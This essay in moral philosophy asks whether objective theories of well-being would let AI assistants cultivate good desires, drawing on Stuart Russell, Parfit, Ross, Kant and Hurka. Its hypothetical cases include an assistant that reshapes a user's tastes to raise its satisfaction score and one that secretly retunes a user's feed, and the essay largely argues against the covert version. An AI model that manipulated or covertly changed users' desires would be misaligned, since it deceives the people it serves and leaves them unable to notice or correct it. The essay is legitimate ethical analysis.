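# Whether objective value would permit AI to cultivate good desires

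## The ban on shaping desires and the theories of value behind it

Preference shaping is any influence that changes what a person wants, as opposed to telling her how to get it. Parents, schools, friends and advertisers all do it. Many proposals for beneficial AI start from the idea that an AI should find out what people want and help them get it without changing what they want, or at least not on purpose. The ban, as the term is used here, is the rule that an AI must not deliberately change people's preferences. It has a total form and weaker forms that rule out only certain means, such as deception.

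An opposing view would allow some shaping of desires. If some things are good for people whether or not they want them, an AI that led people to want those things might benefit them, as a good teacher does. Deliberately shaping preferences with that aim is called cultivation. Whether an AI may do it depends partly on what makes a human life go well, which philosophers have long debated, and partly on who may act on the answer.

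### What is good for a person

Philosophers use "well-being" for what is ultimately good for a person, which may include friendship but not things that are useful only as means, such as money. Roger Crisp's *Well-Being*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, divides theories of well-being into hedonism (only pleasure and pain count), desire theories and objective-list theories, following the now standard division that Derek Parfit set out in 1984. The dispute over the ban is mainly between desire theories and objective-list theories.

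According to preference-satisfaction theory, as economists usually call a desire theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood, 2014) gives the simplest version, in which stronger desires count for more and the desired thing must happen, but the person need not feel any satisfaction. The theory owes much of its influence to welfare economics, since economists can observe choices but cannot easily measure pleasure. The economist John Harsanyi stated the principle of "preference autonomy": in deciding what is good for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences".

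The simple version has trouble with desires based on mistakes. A person may want a slice of cherry pie without knowing that she has become allergic to cherries. Many defenders therefore count only the desires she would have if she knew the relevant facts. But Crisp argues that a theory on which she benefits from getting something she would want once informed, but does not want now, is really an objective-list theory that uses desires as evidence of what is good for her.

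In one of Parfit's cases, which bears directly on preference shaping, someone offers to inject you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with a very strong desire for another dose, the supply will never run out, and the drug gives no pleasure. If well-being is the sum of satisfied desires, the offer is a good one, because it creates a strong desire each day and then satisfies it. Parfit thought that few people would accept. He concluded that only desires about one's life as a whole, or about a large part of it, should count, and most people have a desire of that kind not to become addicts. Heathwood replies that some people have no such desires. He also mentions two worries that the theory has yet to settle, about desires created by subliminal advertising and about adaptive preferences, which are desires that have adjusted to bad circumstances, so that a person who has learned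 to want little gets everything she wants.

Objective-list theory avoids these cases by defining well-being as having several objective goods, which are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, proposes achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue; other lists include knowledge. Such a list can specify what is good for people without explaining why. Much of the theory's appeal comes from examples of lives that seem poor although the people living them want nothing else. Heathwood (2014), in *Subjective theories of well-being*, collects several, among them John Rawls's man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass and Thomas Nagel's intelligent adult whom a brain injury reduces to the condition of a contented infant. Most people pity the second man even though all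 his remaining desires are met. Some defenders of preference-satisfaction theory insist that such lives are good for the people living them.

The two camps disagree about an old question, whether people want friendship because it is good to have or it is good to have because they want it. This way of drawing the line is itself disputed. In Wall and Sobel's *The Subjective/Objective Distinction in Well-being* (2025), Wall argues that rival definitions of "subjective" sort the same theories differently. He proposes to reserve the word for theories on which something can be good for a person because of attitudes that nothing warrants. There are also hybrid theories, on which a person benefits only when she wants or enjoys something that is worth wanting.

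Perfectionism is a broader family of views that derive ethics or politics from an objective account of the good life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) distinguishes two versions. In the human-nature version, which goes back to Aristotle, a good life develops the capacities that make us human, such as reason. The objective-goods version names the goods directly, without appealing to human nature, which makes it very close to objective-list theory. Human-nature perfectionists need an account of human nature that explains why developing exactly these capacities is good, and some critics doubt that one exists. Objective-goods perfectionists have to explain why some things are on the list and others are not. Neither version commits its holders to one best way of living, since people's talents differ, and friendship and understanding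 may both be good without any common scale for ranking a life rich in one against a life rich in the other.

None of these theories prescribes how to treat other people. Fletcher points out in a footnote that even if something would be good for you, it does not follow that others may foist it on you. Crisp adds that someone could hold a highly elitist view of well-being and still forbid all paternalism, and reads John Stuart Mill as coming close to that position.

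### Moral realism is a separate question

Moral realism is the view that some value claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes. Anti-realism denies this. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* also records a weaker usage, on which a realist need only think that moral judgements are beliefs and that some of them are true.) This debate is easy to confuse with the one over objective-list theories, because both use the word "objective". An objective-list theory is an account of what is good for people, whereas realism is a view about what makes any such account true.

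Realism about value and objective list theory are independent. A realist can accept preference-satisfaction theory, on which what benefits a person is getting what she wants, and hold that the theory is true regardless of what anyone thinks about it. Chappell (2021) points out in *Is Objective List Theory "Spooky"?* that expressivists, who are anti-realists and take value judgements to express attitudes rather than report facts, can accept an objective list. Whatever account they give of "getting what you want matters", they can also give of "friendship matters, wanted or not".

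Chappell mainly argues against the suspicion that an objective list theory introduces something metaphysically strange that a desire-based theory avoids. It is a psychological fact that a person values something, but the claim that her valuing it makes it worth pursuing for her sake is already a claim about value. If such claims are strange, the desire-based theory is strange too. A commenter on the post raised a stronger version of the worry. If the goods on a list share nothing except being good for people, their goodness looks like a further, irreducible property, whereas a hedonist can say that being good for someone just is being pleasant. Chappell replied that every theory, including hedonism, has to stop explaining at some point. That seems right, although hedonism still stops at a simpler point.

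Realism alone is not enough to oppose the ban on AI shaping people's desires. A realist who accepts preference-satisfaction theory has no list of goods that AI could teach people to desire. To defend cultivating desires, she also needs an objective account of what is good for people.

### Machines that serve preferences

The idea that AI should serve preferences has an influential statement in the work of the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, argues against what he calls the standard model, in which engineers give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it however badly they chose. He proposes three principles instead:

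1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

The second principle contributes most to safety, because a machine that is uncertain about what people want has a reason to ask them, accept correction and let them switch it off.

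Russell uses "preference" broadly, to cover everything a person might care about, however far ahead. If you watched two films, each showing in full detail a future life you might lead, the life you would choose is the one you prefer. He avoids the word "values" because it suggests moral judgement, and the machine is meant to serve the preferences each person has, not to look for "one ideal set of preferences". An engineer can adopt this rule without believing preference-satisfaction theory, but a machine that follows the rule will treat people as though the theory were true.

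Much of the field takes a similar approach, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call "preferentist" in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They count reinforcement learning from human feedback among its products. In this method, developers train a model to produce the outputs that people rate higher. They object that people build preferences out of reasons and values, so a system that treats preferences as basic leaves out those reasons and values.

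Russell's warning about preference shaping concerns the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. Operators set these algorithms to maximise the chance that users click. An algorithm can do this by showing people what they like, but Russell argues that it is more profitable to change what they like so that their clicks become easier to predict, and that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. The algorithm can do this without understanding politics, because it adjusts itself towards whatever raises clicks over time, and it can affect users' minds. In the book, Russell lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. In a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he says only that the effect "may be contributing" to polarisation, which is the safer claim. The argument for a ban depends only on the incentive, which exists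 whether or not any given platform has acted on it.

### Why satisfaction alone does not give the ban

A machine devoted to satisfying human preferences might also change them. Suppose Ana has ten wants of equal strength, and her AI assistant can meet four of them. The assistant could also spend some months working on her tastes, after which she would have ten different wants, nine of which it could meet. If its designers score it on the share of her wants that it has met at the end of the year, leaving her alone earns 4 out of 10 and reshaping her tastes earns 9 out of 10. The assistant therefore reshapes them, by the same reasoning as Parfit's drug dealer.

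If the designers instead score the assistant on the ten wants Ana has today, reshaping her no longer raises its score, because the nine easy wants are not among the ten. But the rule also stops welcome growth, because wants she has yet to discover are not counted either. For example, piano lessons might give her a love of music that she would welcome, but take so much of her time that the assistant could meet only three of today's wants. Its score would drop from 4 to 3, so it would steer her away from the piano.

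Asking Ana afterwards does not distinguish the lessons from the reshaping. She would be glad of the lessons, but with nine in ten of her desires satisfied, she might well be glad of the reshaping too. Parfit's remedy is to count only her desires about her life as a whole. This helps if she now has a settled wish not to be reshaped by a machine, but an assistant that can change her tastes may be able to change that wish too.

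Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that a system aimed at current preferences may still shift them in undesirable ways, and that averaging over a person's past, present and future selves only raises the question of how much each should count. In a later essay, Russell lists an open problem of how to ensure that AI systems gain nothing by making people easier to satisfy. The ban is therefore an addition to the three principles and needs its own justification.

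### Which changes a machine may cause

Russell first distinguishes preference updates from preference changes, which can look alike from outside. In a preference update, a person learns more about what she already prefers. Russell says he has never tasted durian, a fruit that some people love and others compare to sewage. There is a fact about whether he would like it, and he could learn it by taking a bite. In a preference change, the new preference does not come from better evidence about the old ones. His extreme examples are drugs and brain surgery.

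Updates to preferences are harmless enough, but changes in them trouble Russell for two reasons. First, it is unclear whether the earlier or the later preferences should govern a decision. This is a difficulty in medicine, where people's wishes about end-of-life care often shift dramatically once they are seriously ill. Second, there seems to be no rational ground for choosing to change. If Harriet, Russell's standard human, prefers A to B, why would she undergo something that will make her prefer B and so choose what she does not now want? The puzzle is sharpest if preferences are the only source of reasons. Someone who believes in objective goods could reply that B may be the better thing to want.

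Russell calls it "completely impossible" to treat human preferences as sacrosanct, so that nothing a machine does may alter them. Every experience can modify a person's preferences, machines modify experiences, and the presence of a useful household robot would probably change what its owner wants. This rules out a ban on all influence, but not a ban on deliberate change, since a machine can affect Ana's tastes without aiming to. However, deliberate and incidental change are harder to separate for a system that can predict how each of its options will alter her than for a friend who changes her unwittingly, because the system must choose an option knowing its predicted effect.

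Russell suggests that machines should learn people's preferences about how their preferences change. He means preferences about the process, not the result, because people who want their desires to change in a particular direction often have the new desire already. If Harriet says she would like to want less cake, she already prefers a future with less cake and needs help acting on that preference. Acceptable processes could include travelling widely, joining a community that takes many moral traditions seriously, or withdrawing for a time to think. Russell calls these "preference-neutral" because the person does not expect them to push her in any particular direction. She still expects to be better off afterwards, as someone who runs an experiment expects to learn something without knowing what. He grants that some people will strongly dispute the label, and they have a case, since parents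 who want their children to keep the family's faith may have a fair idea of which way a year abroad will push the children. Neutrality is also not enough. As Russell says, few people expect hitting themselves on the head to improve their preferences. In choosing his examples, he already relies on some idea of what makes a process good.

Russell is stricter with nudges, the small changes to how a choice is presented that the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommend for steering people towards, say, saving for retirement. He argues that if the new behaviour lasts after the nudge is removed, either the person's preferences or the way she acts on them has changed. Each nudge also rests on a particular definition of a better life, which goes against preference autonomy. He would rather have aids that show people the long-term consequences of their decisions and let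 them decide. The objection is fair against planners who assume that everyone shares their idea of a good life. A perfectionist would accept that nudges rest on such a definition and ask whether it is correct, and a liberal perfectionist would then ask what entitles the planner to act on it.

Russell departs from this position later in the chapter. He writes that better knowledge of how preferences form would help designers avoid changing them by accident, but would also tempt designers to change them on purpose. He first imagines modest measures, such as giving every high-school student a few months in at least two other cultures. He then supposes that people will almost certainly want to go further and raise the "coefficient of altruism", the weight each person gives to the welfare of others, and lower the coefficients of sadism, pride and envy. These aims are not preference-neutral, but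 they do not depend on an objective list either, since reducing sadism protects the sadist's victims even if it does nothing for the sadist. Russell asks whether this would be a good idea and whether machines should help, and quotes Aristotle's view that the main concern of politics is "to engender a certain character in the citizens" and to make them good. He finds the prospect tempting but notes the risks of doing this on a global scale, and concludes only that we "should proceed with extreme caution".

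## The argument from objective value to cultivation

Someone who believes in objective goods, and wants AI to help people desire them, can argue as follows:

1. Some things are good for people whether or not they want them.
2. Wanting those things is itself good for people, or people need to want them in order to obtain them.
3. There is reason to promote other people's good.
4. The AI can tell what is good for a person and can shift her desires towards it.
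5. No moral constraint rules out the means the AI would use.

Therefore the AI may cultivate desires for what is good.

Mara, a hypothetical adult, spends her evenings on a phone game. She has stopped seeing friends and playing the violin, but she says she is content. Her AI assistant runs her calendar and chooses much of what appears on her phone. It could (a) leave her desires alone, (b) argue openly that she is missing something, (c) offer experiences that may make her want music or company, or (d) secretly change what she sees so that she gradually returns to both.

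Premise 5 should be read as the claim that no constraint forbids the means when the person stands to gain from them. If nothing at all ruled out the means, the AI would be permitted to use them for any purpose, and the first four premises would be unnecessary. They matter because most people think that deliberately changing an adult's desires needs a justification. On the narrower reading, the first four premises establish that the person stands to gain, and the fifth establishes that this gain is enough to justify the change.

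### What each premise adds

Premise 1 is the core of objective-list theory. Rice (2013), in *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being*, names loving relationships, meaningful knowledge, autonomy, achievement and pleasure as possible goods, and argues that people's considered judgements support such a theory. Mara's evenings have some value by that list, since she enjoys them. The complaint is that she is missing other goods, which her contentment does not replace.

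Heathwood, in *Happiness and Well-Being*, argues against this premise with the case of Ira, a happy autistic man who kept up friendships through his twenties because people had told him to. He never enjoyed them, they brought him nothing else he wanted, and after letting them lapse he wondered why he had waited so long. Heathwood concludes that the friendships did Ira no good. He generalises this into a "resonance constraint", on which nothing is good in itself for a person unless it engages some positive attitude of hers. A footnote, citing Fletcher, raises the possible reply that perhaps nobody has a friendship without some warmth towards it or the friend, in which case Ira never had any. Mara may be like Ira, or she may have loved her friends and drifted away because she was tired. An objective-list theorist must say that friendship would be good for her either way.

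The argument can work without the strict form of premise 1. Hybrid theories hold that worthwhile things benefit only people who want or enjoy them. If so, Mara misses the benefit because she lacks the desire, which strengthens the case for changing her desires. Even Heathwood can agree that she would gain by coming to love the violin again and playing it, though he cannot say that she would gain more from it than from a game she loved just as much.

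Premise 2 explains why the AI should deal with desires at all. Some goods reach people who have never thought about them, as when fluoride in the water protects their teeth, but an assistant could not give Mara friends just by filling her calendar with dinners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on perfectionism makes the more general point that many of the goods perfectionists value require self-direction, and that nobody can compel another person to take part in a valuable relationship. This supports premise 2 but raises a problem for premise 4, because if a good depends on Mara directing herself, an assistant may be unable to bring it about by directing her. Some philosophers go further and hold that wanting good things is good in itself.

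Perfectionists have understood the claim that there is reason to promote other people's good in different ways. *Perfectionism* (Hurka 2021) describes egoistic versions of the theory, on which each person should pursue her own perfection and has duties to others because justice and benevolence are among her own excellences. On other versions, she has an equally basic reason to promote other people's perfection. In a memoir, *five questions about normative ethics* (2014), Hurka recalls taking a long time to see that perfectionism could give each person the goal of developing everyone's nature and not only her own. It is unclear what an AI assistant should do on an egoistic version, since it may have no perfection of its own to pursue. The argument works better with a version on which anyone who can promote Mara's good has a reason to do so.

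Premise 4 combines a claim about knowledge with a claim about influence. The assistant could know what is good for people in general without knowing what would be good for Mara, who may have given up the violin because of a bad wrist, or stopped seeing her friends because they treated her badly. Even if the assistant is right about what would be good for her, it may not be authorised to act on that view.

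Much of the dispute over the ban concerns premise 5, since someone can accept the other four and still think it wrong to deceive an adult for her own good. Rice's list of objective goods also includes autonomy. If it belongs there, an assistant that damages Mara's autonomy for the sake of her music takes away one objective good to supply another.

A different argument reaches a similar conclusion without premise 1. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points to fields that already accept some deliberate preference shaping. Feminist and critical race scholars argue that unequal power shapes what people want from work, care and self-advocacy, so one cannot take those preferences at face value. Bioethicists distinguish autonomous preferences from those formed under coercion or illness. The paper treats shaping in such cases as a necessary response to "distorted preferences". On this view, a preference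 is distorted because of how it arose, whatever it is for. If the makers of Mara's game engineered her attachment to it, her assistant could try to loosen that attachment without claiming that the violin is better than the game. But the argument gives the assistant no direction once the distortion is gone, and Mara might freely choose another game. The argument also needs a standard for distortion. If that standard is what Mara would want if she saw clearly what is worth wanting, the argument relies on objective value after all.

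### What Mara's assistant would have to assume

Leaving Mara's desires alone requires none of the five premises, so it is the natural choice for anyone who doubts them. It is harder than it sounds, because an assistant that learns from her history will keep offering the game she has chosen on most evenings. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that an AI that anchors users to their present values may prevent the experiences through which people grow, and proposes that the AI rapidly update its model of the user's values. Rapid updating helps if Mara is already changing, but otherwise it only makes the assistant better at supplying the game.

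Open argument counts as preference shaping because the assistant argues in order to change what Mara wants, so the total ban forbids it. Few people would want a ban that strict. To justify open argument, the assistant may need very little from the five premises. If it reminds Mara that she used to call her Thursday quartet the best part of the week, it appeals to preferences she has had, and she may find that she still has them. If it argues that friendship is worth having whether or not she now wants it, it needs an objective good and a reason to promote it, but only part of premise 4. It must have good grounds for what it tells her, and she judges whether they are good enough. Open argument is hard to object to as a means as long as the assistant is honest and stops when she asks.

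*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how language models can disempower their users, makes a distinction that would allow for this. Its criteria for detecting distorted values exclude "genuine moral learning", in which a user reflects on the AI's perspective, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the new view is authentically hers. The feeling alone would be a poor test, because Mara might feel the same after a successful secret campaign. But she cannot reflect on a view that nobody has shown her, so requiring reflection better distinguishes moral learning from secret influence.

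Suppose instead that the assistant tells her that a member of her old quartet is playing nearby and offers to book a seat. This option relies on the first three premises, and it depends more than argument does on the assistant's ability to predict her, because the assistant must judge which experiences might awaken a taste. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites L. A. Paul's argument that some experiences transform a person's values, and adds that these are mostly inaccessible to AI assistants. Mara has played before, so there is better evidence about her than about a beginner. Stuart Russell's preference for neutral experiences would still count against the concert, since both she and the assistant can see which way it is likely to push her. Whether the means are acceptable depends on whether she knows why the assistant is suggesting the concert, because only then can she turn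 down the attempt to cultivate her taste as well as the ticket.

The argument supports secret retuning only if all five premises hold at full strength. Without telling Mara, the assistant reduces the game's notifications, moves her friends' photographs to the top of her feed and adds violin recordings. She cannot correct the assistant if it has misjudged her, so its judgement has to be right without her help. Premise 5 also has to cover deceiving her about what her own assistant is doing. A defender could say that she might recover her friends and her music sooner this way, and that her feed reflects somebody's choices in any case. *Constructive Alignment* argues that no system that structures interaction is neutral, but this defence ignores that Mara could ask for changes to her feed if she knew its purpose.

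### From permission to obligation

If the five premises are true, the assistant does nothing wrong by cultivating Mara's desires, but it isn't necessarily obliged to cultivate them. People pass over most of the good they could do, usually without blame. The assistant would be obliged to cultivate her desires only if it had a duty of beneficence (a duty to benefit others) that extended to goods the recipient does not want, and no stronger duty against doing so.

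The philosopher W. D. Ross believed in a duty of roughly this kind in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He counted virtue, knowledge and, with certain limits, pleasure as good in themselves. He reasoned that a virtuous disposition is equally good whether it is mine or yours, so it seems to be my duty to bring it about in either of us. In his view, the duty of beneficence rests on the fact that we can improve other people "in respect of virtue, or of intelligence, or of pleasure". He called beneficence a *prima facie* duty, meaning that a person ought to fulfil it unless another duty outweighs it.

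Two of Ross's other duties bear on Mara's case. The duty not to injure people is more stringent than the duty to benefit them, which is why we do not generally think it right to steal from one person to give alms to another. The duty of fidelity covers promises, including the implicit promise not to lie that Ross thought people make by entering into conversation. He thought promises normally come before benevolence, and give way only when the good at stake is very great and the promise comparatively trivial. Mara presumably took on her assistant on the understanding that it would not secretly try to change her. Getting her back to the violin would be a real good, but it is not comparable to rescuing someone from danger. Ross's theory could therefore make open argument a duty and still forbid secret retuning.

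Immanuel Kant denied that anyone has a duty to perfect other people. Baron and Fahmy explain in *Beneficence and Other Duties of Love in The Metaphysics of Morals* that Kant held that everyone must adopt two ends, one's own perfection and other people's happiness, and that these cannot be interchanged. A person's perfection consists in setting her own ends by her own concepts of duty, so a duty to perfect her would require me to do something that only she can do. I should promote her happiness as she understands it: "It is for them to decide what they count as belonging to their happiness." Kant made an exception for young children. He also allowed me to refuse to give her what I think will not make her happy, provided she has no right to demand it. A Kantian assistant could decline to buy Mara more credits for the game, unless her contract entitles her to that service, but it could have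 no duty to give her different desires.

Kant's argument leaves more room for help than it first appears to. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on perfectionism accepts that people cannot directly perfect one another, but argues that they can secure conditions in which others develop themselves. Baron and Fahmy read Kant as allowing help from friends as long as the person herself starts the process and takes charge of it. If Mara mentions that she misses the violin, finding her a teacher fits this description, but deciding for her that she ought to miss it does not.

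Anyone who accepts a duty to perfect others must also say how demanding it is. In a consequentialist version of perfectionism, everyone shares the goal of developing all human beings as fully as possible, and each person must give other people's development the same weight as her own. That may be too demanding, and one remedy is a prerogative that allows each person to favour her own life to a reasonable degree. But this prerogative protects the helper, and an AI assistant may have no life of its own to protect and does not get tired, so nothing about the assistant would limit how much it did to improve Mara. The limit would have to come from Mara's right to refuse or from a point at which her life is good enough. Objective-goods perfectionists can set such a point, because a successful life plausibly requires only a threshold amount of friendship, knowledge and aesthetic experience. Mara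 would need some friends and perhaps some music, but the assistant would have no duty to make her a soloist.

Many perfectionists also believe in duties to oneself, such as a duty to develop one's talents whether or not one wants to. Mara may be neglecting such a duty. But others need not be entitled to enforce a duty to oneself, and Mara's would not by itself give her assistant any standing to act. Duties to oneself therefore need not invite paternalism, though some people reject them out of that fear.

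An obligation to cultivate good desires would also put a company at fault if its assistant left Mara to her game. *Positive Alignment* (2026) notes that designing AI for human flourishing adds a layer of moral and legal responsibility. It asks who developers would answer to if such a system failed or systematically disadvantaged certain groups, and leaves open who has the standing to define flourishing.

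### What moral realism contributes

Moral realism does not appear in any of the five premises, and it is independent of objective-list theory. Philosophers have combined both realism and anti-realism with each kind of theory about what benefits a person.

Ross was a realist about duties as well as goods. He described a *prima facie* duty as "an objective fact involved in the nature of the situation", and he held that duties of fidelity are as much facts as duties of beneficence. Heathwood holds that morality is objective but well-being is subjective. He argues that setting a cat on fire for fun would still be wrong if everyone came to think it innocent, but that friendship does not benefit a person who is unmoved by it.

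The anti-realist Bertrand Russell (1961) argued in *Science and Ethics*, first published in 1935, that "this is good in itself" expresses a wish, "Would that everybody desired this," and so is neither true nor false. He still had firm views about which lives are better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Moral Philosophy* reports that he would not have preferred a pig's life to a human one, however pleasant the pig's life was, and that he admired knowledge enough to prefer Newton to an oyster. He called his practical judgements roughly hedonistic, but his ideal of life was close to perfectionism. The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare took moral judgements to be prescriptions, and argued from there to a form of utilitarianism that aims to satisfy preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, he counted Aristotle as partly one of the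 first prescriptivists, although Aristotle is also an ancestor of perfectionism.

Applied to Mara, the four positions come out roughly like this:

| | Objective goods | Preference satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| **Realist** | Ross: some things are good for Mara as a matter of fact, and equally factual duties limit what the assistant may do about it. | Heathwood: Mara benefits only from what engages her own attitudes, but whether the assistant would wrong her does not depend on anyone's attitudes. |
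| **Anti-realist** | Bertrand Russell: to call knowledge good is to wish that Mara and everyone else desired it. | Hare: "satisfy Mara's preferences" is a prescription and does not describe a moral fact. |

Realism alone does not settle whether AI may cultivate good desires, because realists can consistently disagree about it. G. E. Moore believed that goodness is a real property and that the only duty is to produce as much good as possible. Ross objected that this reduces other people to possible beneficiaries of one's actions. Moore's principle would permit secretly retuning Mara's feed if that did the most good, although he advised people to keep to generally useful rules, which might protect her in practice. Another realist could share Moore's view of goodness but hold that the duty not to manipulate people is an equally objective fact and has no exceptions, so the retuning would always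 be wrong.

The choice of column doesn't settle the matter either. As Ana's case showed, aiming to satisfy desires can give a reason to replace them with ones that are easier to satisfy. A preference-satisfaction theorist who wants to forbid this needs a separate principle about which desires count or which means are wrong, and she can hold that principle whether she is a realist or an anti-realist.

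Anti-realism doesn't protect Mara either. Bertrand Russell wrote that a person who judges something good wishes others to desire it, and will "try to rouse these desires in other people" if he knows how. He thought this as legitimate as logical proof. *Science and Ethics* ends by recommending "the cultivation of large and generous desires" through intelligence, happiness and freedom from fear. Russell also saw that people with worse aims could use the same methods. He imagined a legislator with no selfish motive who believes that women should submit to men, or that knowledge is dangerous for the lower classes, and who designs moral instruction to make people feel wicked for pursuing purposes other than his. A developer with millions of users could similarly shape their desires, and would not need to pass a law to do it.

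Some anti-realists could not use the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on anti-realism distinguishes those who deny that moral properties exist from those who think they exist but are not objective. The first group includes error theorists, who hold that moral judgements aim to state facts but fail. An error theorist who extends this view to every kind of value can assert neither that friendship is good for Mara nor that it would be wrong to manipulate her.

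The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer has moved from one row of the table to the other. In the Institute of Art and Ideas' *Mapping morality* (2022), an interviewer asks him what led him from anti-realism to realism. When he was first leaning towards realism, one of the moral truths he suggested was that people's preferences should be satisfied. He was changing his mind about the status of moral claims but had not yet given up preference utilitarianism.

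Realism affects what premise 4 requires. If there are facts about what is good for Mara, the assistant has to get them right, and she, the assistant and its developer could all be mistaken about them. On Bertrand Russell's account, there are no facts about which ends are good, so an AI that "can tell what is good" can at most tell what somebody wishes everyone desired. Mara would then need to know whose wish the AI was following.

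## Why it may matter what a person wants

According to the second premise of the argument for cultivation, people's desires matter as more than possible obstacles, even if things like knowledge and friendship are good for people whether or not they want them. Some of its defenders hold that wanting good things is good in itself, and others that good things do little or nothing for a person until she embraces them. Someone who believes in objective goods but rejects this premise could ask an AI to supply those goods and to consider people's desires only when they get in the way.

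### Hurka's recursive account

The philosopher Thomas Hurka has worked out in detail the view that good desires are good in themselves. Hurka (2010), in *Right Act, Virtuous Motive*, credits the idea to a group of philosophers writing around 1900, among them G. E. Moore and W. D. Ross. It starts from a list of basic goods and evils. The exact list matters little, and for illustration he takes pleasure and knowledge as the goods and pain and false belief as the evils. Four rules then add to the list:

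1. Loving something good for itself is good.
2. Loving something evil for itself is evil.
3. Hating something evil for itself is good.
4. Hating something good for itself is evil.

Loving something, in this sense, means desiring it, pursuing it or taking pleasure in it, and hating it means wanting it gone or being pained by it. The account is recursive because its rules also apply to their own results. If knowledge is good, then a child's curiosity is good, and so is her father's desire for her to be curious.

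A student who wants to know some chemistry only because she has an exam does not love knowledge for itself, as Hurka means it. Hurka allows that a person may want knowledge because she thinks it is good, or may simply be curious without thinking about its value, and he counts both desires as good. So an AI trying to cultivate a love of learning would not have to teach philosophy, but it would have to do more than award badges for finished lessons, since a user might come to want only the badges.

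Hurka's book for general readers, *The Best Things in Life*, lists friendship as a good alongside pleasure, knowledge, achievement and virtue, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. But in *Value Theory*, Hurka (2014) suggests that a loving relationship may not be a separate good. It may be so valuable because it combines several other goods to a high degree: enjoyment, a thorough knowledge of another person, long-term goals that reach beyond oneself, and virtue, since each friend cares about the other's happiness and character for their own sake. If that is right, wanting certain things for another person is part of being their friend, whereas someone can know the periodic table without being curious about it.

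Cruelty falls under the second rule. Another person's pain is evil, so enjoying it is evil too. Hurka thinks a cruel person's pleasure is good as pleasure and evil as malice, and that the evil usually outweighs the good, though he makes an exception for laughing hard at a comedian's mildly malicious joke. The rule applies even if the cruel person never hurts anyone, so a man who only daydreams about his neighbour's ruin would still be better without the wish.

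The recursive account therefore makes desires a direct target of improvement, unlike preference-satisfaction theory. If satisfied desires are what is good, and stronger desires count for more, people should develop a passionate desire that grass be green and that two plus two equal four. Hurka explains that most defenders of the theory avoid this result by treating the thing a person wants as the good and her wanting it as a condition of its being good. Acquiring a desire can then be worthwhile if it helps to satisfy a deeper one, but the theory gives no guidance on what the deepest desires should be. Hurka thinks that value should guide desire, so it makes sense to ask whether a desire is good before asking whether it is satisfied.

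The strength of desires also matters. Ideally, a person would want a pleasure for someone else ten times as much if it were ten times as great. Small departures from this are only shortfalls, but large ones are vices. Hurka explains selfishness and cowardice as cases of badly divided concern. Loving something that is neither good nor evil is harmless in itself, but it becomes a fault when someone loves such a thing much more than she loves something good. Hurka calls this fault fetishism. Mara's attachment to her phone game might be a mild case, although her enjoyment of it has some value.

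Better proportioned desires also lead to better conduct. Hurka imagines a woman who cares 30 per cent more about her own good than about other people's. Offered nine units of good for herself or ten for somebody else, she takes the nine, which is the wrong choice if she ought to do the most good. She would rightly give up her own share if it were only seven. An AI that reduced her bias would be adjusting something very like Stuart Russell's coefficient of altruism. But most of the benefit would go to other people, so this is a weaker reason to think the change would be good for her.

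### How much a good desire is worth

Hurka argues that a good attitude is always worth less than the particular thing it is an attitude to. Compassion for someone in pain is good, but a world with the pain and the compassion is no better than a world with neither. Suppose an attitude can have at most half the value of its object. If a piece of knowledge is worth 10, Mara's love of it is worth at most 5, and her father's wish that she love it is worth at most 2.5. If an assistant could either teach Mara something or only make her want to know it, it should teach her. Anyone who relies on Hurka to defend cultivating desires has to accept this limit, which counts against a system that improves people's tastes without helping them get what they want.

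The account also leaves a gap in the argument for cultivation, because Hurka's rules concern what is good, while premise 2 concerns what is good *for* the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates an excellent life from a life high in well-being, because excellence may require sacrifices. A nurse, for example, might be distressed every day by her patients' suffering. By the third rule her distress is good, and most people would admire her for it, but it is hard to believe that being miserable makes her better off. A perfectionist can reply that she is better off in one respect and worse off in another. That reply won't persuade someone who thinks that virtue benefits other people, or nobody in particular. On that view, the recursive account gives a reason other than Mara's well-being to improve her desires.

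### The endorsement constraint

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that something cannot make a person's life better if she thinks it has no value, a claim known as the endorsement constraint. The Canadian political philosopher Will Kymlicka similarly argued that imposing values on someone who rejects them cannot improve her life, because she has to lead it "from the inside". Both used the idea to argue against governments that try to impose a good way of life. If they are right, such a government fails by its own standard, because the people it means to help gain nothing.

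Sládeček (2021), in *Perfectionism and Endorsement Constraint*, reviews the objections to the endorsement constraint. Hurka distinguishes a strong form, on which an activity has no value unless the person endorses it, from a weak form, on which endorsement only adds a great deal of value. He finds the strong form absurd, because Franz Kafka was dissatisfied with work that readers now count among the masterpieces of the last century, and his dissatisfaction did not make it worthless. A defender of Dworkin could answer that the quality of the books does not settle whether writing them made Kafka's life better for him. The weak form is easier to believe, but it does not rule out imposing goods on people, since an excellent activity that someone does grudgingly may still be worth more than a trivial one that she loves. Hurka adds that endorsement cannot give value to an activity that has none.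 Sládeček replies that people enjoy trivial things, and that a list of goods with no room for such enjoyment would be cold.

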